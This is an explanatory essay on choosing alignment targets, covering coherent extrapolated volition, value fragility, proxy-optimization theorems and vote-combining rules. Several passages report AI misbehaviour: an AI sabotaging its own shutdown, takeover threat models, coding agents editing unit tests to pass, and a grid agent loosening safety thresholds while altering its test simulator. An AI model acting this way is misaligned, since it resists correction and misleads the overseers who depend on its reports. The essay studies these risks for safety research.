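# Value fragility and the case for aiming AI at less than full coherent extrapolated volition

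## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its older questions is what target the builders of a very powerful AI should try to give it, meaning the outcome, task or rule of conduct it should pursue or follow. An especially ambitious answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2004. An AI with this target would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, wherever those wishes agreed. Much less ambitious targets include bringing about a future that is decent by ordinary standards, finishing a single job, or following operators' orders and letting them switch the AI off.

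People who want to aim AI at something less than CEV are largely worried about error. If human value is fragile, meaning that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing by the right ones, then a target as intricate as CEV leaves very little room for error. Supporters of CEV share this worry. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, reserves CEV for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. It recommends limited tasks for a first advanced AI.

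Set out as numbered premises, with the conclusion last, the case for a smaller target runs:

1. A goal that captures all of human value is very hard to specify and to instil in an AI.
2. A smaller goal is easier to specify and instil.
3. A smaller goal gives an AI less reason to seize power.
4. So an AI with the smaller goal is safer.

Premise 2 is about how likely the builders are to give the AI the goal they intend, while premise 3 is about what the AI would have reason to do once it has its goal. Somebody could accept either and reject the other. For example, the builders might describe a small goal perfectly, and controlling the world might still help the AI achieve it.

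Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an early case for task-sized goals, discusses both how hard a goal is to describe and how much power an AI needs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The entry suggests that a description of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients might be simpler than a description of everything that matters. The hope is to reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A system with limited jobs also does not have to be as powerful as possible, so its builders could in principle hold its abilities at the level the jobs require. This concerns how much power people need to give the AI, which isn't quite the same as how much power the AI has reason to seek. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, comes closer to premise 3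 as written. It argues that if developers grant an AI the things it wants that are easy for them to provide, the AI has less to gain by disempowering them.

The counter-argument to premise 3 is that an AI with a limited goal may still need power to achieve that goal, make sure it has been achieved and defend it. An AI whose only goal is to cure one disease could use laboratories, money and computing time to find the cure, and more of them to check that it works in every patient. Protection from interference would also help, because anyone who switches the AI off halfway also stops the cure. A short forum post, *Laziness in AI*, lists the same three uses of power for almost any goal and proposes laziness as the remedy.

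A "smaller" goal may still be large. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI may be capable of full satisfaction without being easy to satisfy. A goal that needs a single solar system has a limit, but that limit is of little use to the people who live there.

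### Goals, utility functions and hard optimization

Much of this debate borrows its picture of a goal from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the expected utility of the action:

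EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A maximizer is an agent that takes whichever available action has the highest total.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the stock example of an AI asked to paint a car pink. Its utility function could be the number of pink cars in existence, in which case more is always better and the AI never finishes. The function could instead be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. This second function describes a bounded goal, which is one that an agent can fully achieve, so that beyond some point more of the outcome adds no value.

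When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability of success. Suppose that a brush and a tin of paint give a 0.999 chance of a pink car, and that a much more elaborate plan, with spare cars and a guard on the garage, gives 0.9999. A maximizer ranks the elaborate plan higher, although the difference is only 0.0009, because the function doesn't include effort or expense.

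Optimizing hard means searching a very wide range of plans and continuing to prefer tiny improvements of this kind. A weak system with the pink-car function paints a car because it can't think of much else. A far more capable system with the same function ranks plans by the same number, but its options include plans the weak one could never have found or carried out. Alignment researchers worry about goals that look harmless in today's systems because the goal can stay fixed while the range of the search grows.

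The model of an agent as a utility maximizer is contested. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges several of its assumptions about human beings, including that people approximately maximize expected utility and that preferences adequately represent what people value. The model may also fit AI systems poorly. An AI might follow rules about its own conduct, such as never lying, that are hard to express as a ranking of outcomes. Developers also don't write a utility function into a large language model, so its "goal" usually means whatever its behaviour reliably pushes towards. It is an open question how closely a capable AI would resemble a maximizer.

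### Instrumental convergence

The worry about power rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, one of two theses about intelligent machines that Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Steve Omohundro had argued along these lines in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever AI need not have good aims.

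The reasoning applies even to small goals. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, gives the example of an AI that has to bring somebody a cup of coffee. The AI can't deliver coffee while it is turned off, so if it ranks plans by how well they deliver coffee, it will favour those in which nobody turns it off. It doesn't need to fear death or love power to do this. Money, computing power and influence over other people are useful in a great many plans for the same reason. Power-seeking, in this literature, means acquiring such things because they help with many different goals. The extreme case is takeover, in which an AI gains control of the world that humans cannot take back.

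An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Most people have a reason to want more money, but they don't rob banks. Whether an AI acts on a reason will also depend on what it would have to give up to try, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it cares about.

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether current AI systems already show this pattern. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that an AI sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and connected the result to Omohundro's prediction. A commenter on the forum post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* objects that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, looked into the case and found that the models were mostly confused about their instructions. A forum comment can't settle the matter, but it does point to a real difficulty in interpreting such experiments, since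 a system that blocks its own shutdown might be protecting its task or might have misunderstood it.

### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Two ideal types recur in this report. A sovereign AI is one that people trust to steer the future by its own goals without accepting correction. The standard example is an AI running CEV. Bostrom contrasts the sovereign with the "genie", which carries out orders, and Arbital uses "Task AGI" for a genie whose orders are each limited in scope. A Task AGI can query its user before and during a job, so its builders don't have to settle every detail in advance.

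A sovereign with excellent goals would still have taken over, in the sense given above. If it worked exactly as its builders hoped, humans would have a wonderful future but no way to take back control. Whether an AI takes over is therefore a separate question from whether the result is good, and premise 3 is only about takeover.

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, retrain it or shut it down, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist when doing so serves its goals. Those reasons come from instrumental convergence, and they apply even to an AI with a small goal. The coffee machine, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off. An AI with a large goal can also be corrigible, since it could help to redesign a whole economy and still stop as soon as someone told it to.

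### Three meanings of "less ambitious"

People who recommend aiming lower do not always recommend the same thing, and at least three different quantities can shrink.

One way to aim at less than full coherent extrapolated volition is to lower the standard for how good the outcome has to be. The AI still looks after the world at large, but it aims for what is here called a modest utopia, a future in which everyone is safe and prosperous, say, rather than the best future possible. Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, suggests in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) that people might recognize even the future of a somewhat misaligned AI as a wondrous utopia, just not the very best one. She is discussing what a near miss would be like, but her suggestion also makes a modest utopia attractive as a deliberate target. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines the separate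 question of how large a target the very good futures present, and whether a society could reach a near-best future without deliberately aiming for one.

Designers can instead narrow the AI's scope. An AI built to cure one disease has nothing to do with housing, marriage or the distant future, except where these interfere with the cure. Arbital describes a proper task as one that is limited in space, time and effort. *Bounded AI might be viable* develops a related proposal for systems that work within a particular domain and whose possible effects people can reliably reason about.

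An AI can also be limited in how hard it pursues a goal, so that it stops when the result is good enough. Arbital calls this mild optimization. If asked for one pink car, the AI paints one pink car without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. One attempt at such a design is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it would accept the plan that uses a brush and a tin of paint. But it would also accept the plan with the guarded garage, because a threshold excludes only plans that are too poor, not those that are too extreme.

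These quantities vary independently. Safety and prosperity for everyone may be a modest ideal, but it covers the whole planet and has no end date, and a maximizer could pursue it as hard as possible. Curing one disease is a narrow goal, but an AI could strip the Earth of resources to gain the last fraction of a percent of certainty that it had succeeded. An AI could even conceivably pursue CEV mildly. Low impact is a separate property that is easy to confuse with mildness. A low-impact AI tries to change as little as possible beyond its task, but it might try extremely hard to drive its side effects to zero, with strange results. The hope expressed on Arbital is for an AI that combines a small and clearly achievable goal with low impact and mild optimization.

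The difference matters for the numbered argument because premises 2 and 3 have to be true of the same AI. Showing that a narrow task is easy to specify, and that an AI that pursues its goal mildly has a weaker reason to seize power, does not show that a modest utopia is a safe thing to aim for.

### Specifying a goal and instilling it

"Hard to specify and instil" covers two separate tasks. Specifying a goal means defining success precisely enough that a system which meets the definition also does what people wanted. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary exchange about worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After its teachers object and supply examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre. After further explanation, it proposes a human in a simulated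 world. The teachers then have to explain that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one. Each correction adds something that didn't follow from the earlier answers. Happiness is also only one item on a list Yudkowsky borrows from the philosopher William Frankena, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. He argues that these do not reduce to one another.

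Instilling a goal means getting an actual system to adopt it. Specifying a goal and instilling it would be nearly the same job if programmers wrote an AI's goals line by line. Developers of modern systems instead choose examples and a measure of performance, then use gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's billions of internal numbers so that its outputs score better on that measure. They then have to find out what the resulting system pursues in situations unlike its training. It may score well because it has adopted the intended goal, or because it has learned something else that happened to earn the same scores.

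The Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI* (2017) calls the task of getting goals into a machine the value-loading problem, and explains why timing makes it difficult. While an AI is much weaker than its makers, they can shut it down and replace the parts that encode its goals, but it isn't yet intelligent enough to understand the goals they want to give it. By the time it understands them, it may also be able to prevent the replacement.

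A smaller goal could help much more with one of the two jobs than with the other. A short, clear task plainly leaves less to write down. But Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, that nobody knows how to get any goal or disposition robustly into an AI built with modern techniques. On that view, a shorter description leaves the larger part of the problem unsolved. They expect that training an AI to be easy-going would produce something like a superficial patch that would fail as the system became capable of, for instance, curing cancer. In a companion piece, *Can we just make it lazy?*, they call robust laziness an especially difficult target. If they are right about that, premise 2 is false for at least one of the three meanings of "less ambitious".

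## Why a slightly wrong goal might lose almost everything

In his 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail, along with the standards people use to revise it. If he is right, the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal matters a great deal, because a slightly wrong goal will often be much worse.

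Yudkowsky argues mostly by removing one item from human value. A mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, would find the best experience it could produce and have no reason to produce anything else. It would replay that experience until the end of time, across as much of space as it could reach. A mind that valued everything people value except conscious experience might fill the universe with genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. A third mind values the feeling of helping a friend or finding the perfect lover, but doesn't care whether the friend or the lover exists.

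People find endless repetition pointless because they get bored, so an AI that doesn't get bored need not see it that way, however intelligent it is. A maximizer has a reason to explore for a while, since something better might turn up. Once further search is unlikely to find anything better, it does best by repeating the best thing it has found. Yudkowsky thinks that wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, so he sees no reason to expect it in minds with a different origin.

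Complexity and fragility are different properties, though people often confuse them. Value is complex if it has many parts that don't reduce to one another, and fragile if getting one part wrong can ruin the whole. A library is complex but still good after losing one book, whereas a telephone number is very simple and one wrong digit makes it useless. So a long list of human values like Frankena's doesn't establish fragility. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that some items on the list are indispensable. His version is fairly moderate, since he grants that many single losses would leave some value and claims only that there is more than one item whose loss alone would destroy all of it.

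He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who didn't resemble us and whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks that even this taste for strangeness is a human value, and that a paperclip maximizer (an imaginary AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips) wouldn't share it.

These are thought experiments, so their force depends on how the reader reacts. Someone who sees worth in a universe of discoveries made without consciousness can reject the second case. All three also remove an entire dimension of value, so it remains unclear what would happen if an AI had every dimension in a slightly distorted form.

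### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the idea of a missing dimension mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. People's utility U increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. People then give a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

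Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. The robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the process hadn't settled. This can happen to community well-being even if the robot doesn't dislike it, because well-being uses resources that could produce more advertising revenue.

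This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A university department that rewards publication counts may get more good research at first, and then many papers that are variations on one another. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind such effects. In the mildest, the top scorer is disappointing because its score was partly luck. A mechanism that is more serious for fragility can occur at the extremes, where the cases that score highest on a proxy may be quite different from the cases that are best by the standard it stands for, even if the two went together across the whole range that people have observed.

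The first theorem doesn't show any harm, because an attribute's floor might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. One is compactness, which means that for every utility level u, the states that are feasible with the available resources and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without either running out of resources or pushing utility below u. Diminishing returns help make this true, since each further unit of resources devoted to an attribute then adds less utility than the last. The other condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

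In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, costs climb steeply, and an optimizer maximizes happiness alone, ending with a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each good, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, because beauty couldn't fall below zero. Compactness also rules out every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, though proxies can plainly fail under those too.

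Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. If it holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best state, by the first theorem. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, the optimizer eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Both conditions seem plausible for the things people fail to measure. But neither determines how much worse than today the outcome will be, which could be anything from a mild disappointment to Yudkowsky's universe of endless repetition.

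### Whether one good can replace another

Suppose an AI divides 10 units of resources between two goods, so that a + b = 10, and maximizes only a. It chooses a = 10 and b = 0. How much value this loses depends on the true value function.

| True value | Best possible value | Value at a = 10, b = 0 | Share of the best that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| √a + √b | 4.47 (a = b = 5) | 3.16 | about 71% |
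| √(ab) | 5 (a = b = 5) | 0 | none |

The AI makes the same mistake and the same choice in every row. In the first row, a unit of a is as good as a unit of b, so nothing is lost. In the second, both goods have diminishing returns, so a mixture is best, but plenty of one still makes up for much of the loss of the other. In the third, no amount of a compensates for having no b. Fragility therefore depends on whether goods can substitute for one another, which the number of goods doesn't determine.

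Minimal Balance holds in the second and third rows, even though the world in the second keeps most of its value and the world in the third keeps none. Actual Balance distinguishes these cases better. Starting from one unit of each good, the AI raises the value of a world with the second value function from 2 to 3.16, but ruins a world with the third.

Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that consciousness and variety behave like b in the last row. Consciousness is the most plausible candidate, since it's hard to see what could make up for nobody experiencing anything. Beauty or adventure might be more replaceable. Some models of the value of a whole future multiply its components in much the same way. Even then, a little of the missing good can add a lot of value. With a = 9.9 and b = 0.1, the third value function still gives about 20% of the best possible value, although b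 gets only 1% of the resources.

An AI can still lose almost everything when its goal includes every good. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but weigh the attributes differently than people do. They prove that optimizing such a proxy can reduce true value to a given level if and only if some state on the efficient frontier is that bad. On this frontier, one attribute can rise only if another falls. In the budget example, an AI that maximizes 2a + b cares about both goods but still picks a = 10, which leaves b = 0. If true value is √(ab), it is again zero. The AI would have to learn how the goods combine as well as what they are.

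Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued for a more hopeful possibility. If an AI's goal is W + U, where U is true human value and W is something irrelevant, the AI may still keep a large part of U, because sacrificing all of it for slightly more W would leave the AI worse off by its own standard. In the budget example, let W = a and U = √(ab). An AI that maximizes W alone chooses b = 0 and destroys all the value. An AI that maximizes W + U chooses roughly a = 8.5 and b = 1.5, which preserves about 71% of the best achievable value.

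How much value the AI keeps depends on the relative weights of U and W. If W counts ten times as much as U, the AI keeps about 10% of the best value, and if it counts a hundred times as much, about 1%. The AI's goal also has to actually contain U. If training produced a distorted version, such as one that treats a and b as interchangeable, the AI would go back to b = 0. Armstrong's case is a good answer to the idea that any impurity in a goal is fatal, but a weaker answer to the worry that the builders won't get the human part right.

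### What counts as slightly wrong

Fragility is a claim about goals that something actually optimizes. A separate claim is that people with slightly different moral views today would still disagree after long reflection. Either could be true without the other. Many different starting points might lead to the same considered values, even if any error in the final goal would be disastrous. An AI could then start with rather imperfect values and still do well, provided it reflected in the right way before acting on them. Or people's considered values might always differ a little, and the differences might do no great harm. If both claims are true, the problem also arises between humans, since your ideal future would probably look bad to your neighbour.

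Katja Grace doubts that small errors matter as much as the fragility argument implies. Yudkowsky's imaginary minds are of limited use in answering her, because having no boredom at all is a large error. An AI that wanted a bit less novelty than people do might produce a future we'd find slightly monotonous.

Whether a small error can be catastrophic depends on how one measures the distance between two goals. Suppose first that the AI's valuation is within ε of the true one in every possible state of the world. Value isn't fragile by this measure. The AI can overrate the state it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε, so its choice is worth at most 2ε less than the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of at most 0.01 reduce the value of its choice by at most 0.02, however powerful the AI becomes.

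Nobody can check an AI's judgement of every possible state, though. A realistic test covers a sample, and Cross and colleagues show how little a good average result guarantees. They call a proxy catastrophic if, as optimizing power grows without limit, expected true value falls to its minimum regardless of where the world starts and which kind of optimizer is at work. One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

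| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three states out of four but will still steer toward the crash. With more switches, the number of states grows exponentially, so a single misjudged state becomes a tiny share of the total but is just as deadly. In a continuous version of the model, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist no matter how small an error the test tolerates and how rarely it allows a larger one. Their proxy matches the true value function almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst state. A strong enough optimizer will find the spike, even though sampling will probably miss it.

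They acknowledge that such functions are contrived. Their theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Learning systems tend to favour simple functions, and a copy of human values with one absurd spike presumably isn't simple. Whether language models' grasp of human concepts makes large errors rarer is a separate question. The result doesn't resolve Grace's doubt, which is about the errors developers would be likely to make.

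The finite version of the model also gives some reason for hope. If people regard many states as perfect, a proxy is catastrophic only if it gets every one of those states wrong and also overrates a terrible one. So the more states would fully satisfy people, the more error a proxy can contain without counting as catastrophic. This is roughly the hope behind aiming at a modest utopia. But the definition of catastrophe is very narrow. An AI that ranks one disaster equal first with a thousand perfect states would not count as catastrophic, yet it could still choose the disaster.

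Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences a safe goal would have to contain. They consider goals that judge only outcomes. Their lower bound is

information in bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D measures how far a safe level of performance lies above what an AI would achieve by optimizing a goal unrelated to human values. The factor 1/p appears because identifying one safe outcome isn't enough. That outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to cover a great many alternatives. For a coding agent they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the alternatives might number in the millions or billions.

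The bound depends heavily on its assumptions. If the safe level is 0.5, optimizing an unrelated goal yields 0.001, and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is much less than developers routinely use. This is a minimum, so half a gigabyte might not be enough. But the prohibitive figures come from assuming that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those an unrelated goal would produce, which is close to what the fragility argument is meant to prove. The basic theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous.

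### How hard the AI has to push

All of these results concern an optimizer that keeps optimizing. Under weaker optimization, similar goals often recommend similar actions. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might end up with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, and nobody would notice the difference in ordinary use. Strong optimization matters because it finds the unusual cases where the AI's idea of helpfulness and ours recommend different actions. The paperclip maximizer is a misleading example here because paperclips have so little to do with human welfare that even weak optimization for them produces nothing people want.

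Marklund and colleagues give an example closer to current practice. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its goal rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A weak agent might tidy up some code, but a very capable one loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The measured results improve while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

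They also prove that a flawed goal can be useful when the pressure to optimise it is limited. The agent balances its proxy score against a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour, and a number λ sets how heavily the score counts. However strict the limit on how much information the proxy can contain about what people want, some proxy and some λ beat the default, as long as some default policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a good setting exists but gives no procedure for finding it.

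Experiments with language models have produced the same pattern. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models to study what happens when training optimizes such a proxy too hard, and derived scaling laws for the resulting loss. Neth points out that their curves resemble the theoretical ones, in which the proxy keeps rising while true value climbs, levels off and then falls. More recently, coding agents have improved their benchmark scores by modifying the unit tests that were supposed to check their work. Marklund and colleagues cite reports of this, but also observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign and that developers could usually fix the objective afterwards.

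This is good evidence that Goodhart effects are real and get worse under optimization pressure, but much weaker evidence that almost everything of value would be lost. The experiments measure a decline in the quality of a model's answers, in a setting that people can inspect and restart. Extending these results to the fate of civilization requires further assumptions about how goods combine, where the errors lie and how far the optimization goes.

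### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer remedies within their own model. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. If community well-being stays fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But the robot then has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed for it.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. If the robot might do anything to raise its score, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The prospects are better if the robot reduces an omitted attribute only where this serves the proxy. People can then build each new proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Improving that proxy is guaranteed to improve the world for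 a short distance, after which people have to choose again.

If the two remedies are combined, so that each proxy covers only the most and the least valuable attributes at the margin and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that they resorted to a proxy because they couldn't do this. He prefers the cruder rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then trying a better proxy. This rule may not reach the best state, and the first step might already do damage, but it requires much less knowledge.

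Both versions of the remedy require the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to let them replace its goal or turn it off.

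## The range of targets, from full CEV to an acceptable future

CEV is an attempt to build the correction of mistakes into an AI's goal, so that people don't have to keep replacing the goal from outside. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that a list of moral principles would fail in the same way as other incomplete proxies. An AI that faithfully followed ten good principles might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. A longer list would only partly help, because its writers might be wrong about morality in ways they couldn't see. He proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they were better placed to judge, including how they would want the AI to do this.

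### How CEV turns wishes into decisions

CEV extrapolates the wishes of all living humans. Arbital includes small children and uncontacted tribes, but not animals or the dead. The AI would still protect animals if people would want that on reflection. But if the builders included animals' own extrapolated wishes at the start, and these turned out to be horrifying, the mistake could be permanent. There is also a political reason for the boundary, since living people can object to an AI project and "everyone alive" is a simple group for rival parties to agree on.

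The AI then extrapolates each person's wishes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Extrapolation also covers conflicts within a person. Fred might decide to murder Steve on the grounds that Steve harms others, when his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it isn't part of his volition. The AI also has to estimate how people would influence one another as they "grew up farther together", since nobody develops moral views in isolation.

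Yudkowsky expects the AI to estimate what extrapolated people would want, rather than simulate billions of them exactly. It might conclude, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of them would agree to some proposal. He suggests three measures of how far to trust such results. Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Distance ranges from conclusions people would accept as soon as they heard them to ones they would find incomprehensible.

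Next the AI looks for wishes that cohere. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people can counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to block something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

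Where people's wishes diverge, the AI leaves the matter open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but it doesn't choose anyone's pizza toppings. If the whole calculation is too chaotic, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people would want to put in its place, which might be a constitution, another kind of AI or something nobody has thought of. Before he finished the paper, he already doubted its rules on agreement, because requiring broad consensus could also trap people in the programmers' first choices.

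### Why CEV is not for a first attempt

In 2004 CEV was Yudkowsky's plan for what to do with a superintelligent AI, but Arbital describes it as a possible target for a project's second AI. An AI running CEV would be a sovereign with an open-ended mission, which would make it harder to make safe than a Task AGI. Its goal also refers to itself, since people's wishes help determine how the AI should extrapolate their wishes. Phrases such as "knew more" also involve value judgements, such as whether a person has learned something or a clever speaker has merely talked them into it. According to Arbital, CEV would probably have to run on top of an AI that already understands what people mean, which would itself run on top of a system for learning goals. An error in any layer could spoil the result.

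Checking the result is hard too. An example on Arbital has ancient Greeks build CEV, look at the future it would produce, and be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. They will be tempted to overrule it, but if they avoid that temptation by refusing to look, a hidden flaw may turn their world into paperclips. One compromise is a Last Judge, a single person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. That decision is hard if, as Yudkowsky thinks, even an excellent future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

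If AGI is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends building a Task AGI first and using it for some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger. In the meantime, CEV could still be useful as a plan for what to do afterwards, which people who distrust one another could agree to before anyone knew what it would recommend.

### Will the wishes agree, and who decides how to combine them?

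People's extrapolated wishes may not agree. Arbital replies that partial disagreement does no harm, because the AI can help where wishes agree and leave the rest alone. Even someone with circular tastes, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, would like their pizza not to be poisonous. If a calculation finds no agreement on anything, not even on avoiding paperclips, the builders have probably defined extrapolation badly. But they can't keep redefining it until a version passes, because after a dozen failures, the first to pass would probably just have flaws that nobody could see.

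This reply is reasonable, but it makes CEV less ambitious than it looked, because the AI does less when it finds less agreement. With very little agreement, CEV would only prevent a few disasters that almost nobody wants, and a simpler AI might manage that without extrapolating anyone's volition.

Even if every individual has a definite extrapolated volition, somebody has to choose how to combine them. A commenter on the Arbital entry lists rival schemes, including one equal vote for each living person, votes in proportion to present influence, and votes for everybody who has ever lived. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they wouldn't obviously avoid conflict.

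Arbital compares the choice to a scientific dispute. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on the experimental method, and people who disagree about morality might similarly agree on CEV. But the electron has a mass whichever method the physicists use, while humanity may have no single will until someone chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. In that case, there is no independent answer for the rule to match. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different final ones, and doesn't much mind as long as they all lead to a nice place to live. He would allow the programmers about three attempts before accusing them of retrying until they got an answer they liked.

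An example in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) shows how much the rule matters. One way to add up people's utility functions is to first rescale each one so that they all have the same variance across the options. Suppose Bob values only one of N options and considers the others equally worthless. Rescaling makes the gap between his best and worst options about √N, while the gap for someone who considers half the options good and half bad is 2. Bob therefore outweighs about 500 such people if there are a million options, and about five billion if there are 10²⁰. An AI choosing a design for its successor could easily have that many options, in which case Bob would get his way even if billions of people thought his favourite was the worst option.

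### Could serving the group be terrible for its members?

Cederborg argues more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the group's members, however its builders combine the members' wishes. Suppose the AI always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI makes the 49% suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war gives the 49% some protection, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

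One remedy is a parliament in which a delegate for each person bargains as though a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. Arbital had suggested a version of this, borrowed from Bostrom's work on moral uncertainty. A majority then has a reason to make concessions to minorities. Unfortunately, so does everyone who faces a minority of fanatics, as Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to go to hell, and that for everyone else hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the delegates make no deal, the majority's expected value is

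0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The more harm a group wants to do, the more others will give up to prevent it. The majority would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them than letting the fanatics do that harm, so the fanatics can demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, adding that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

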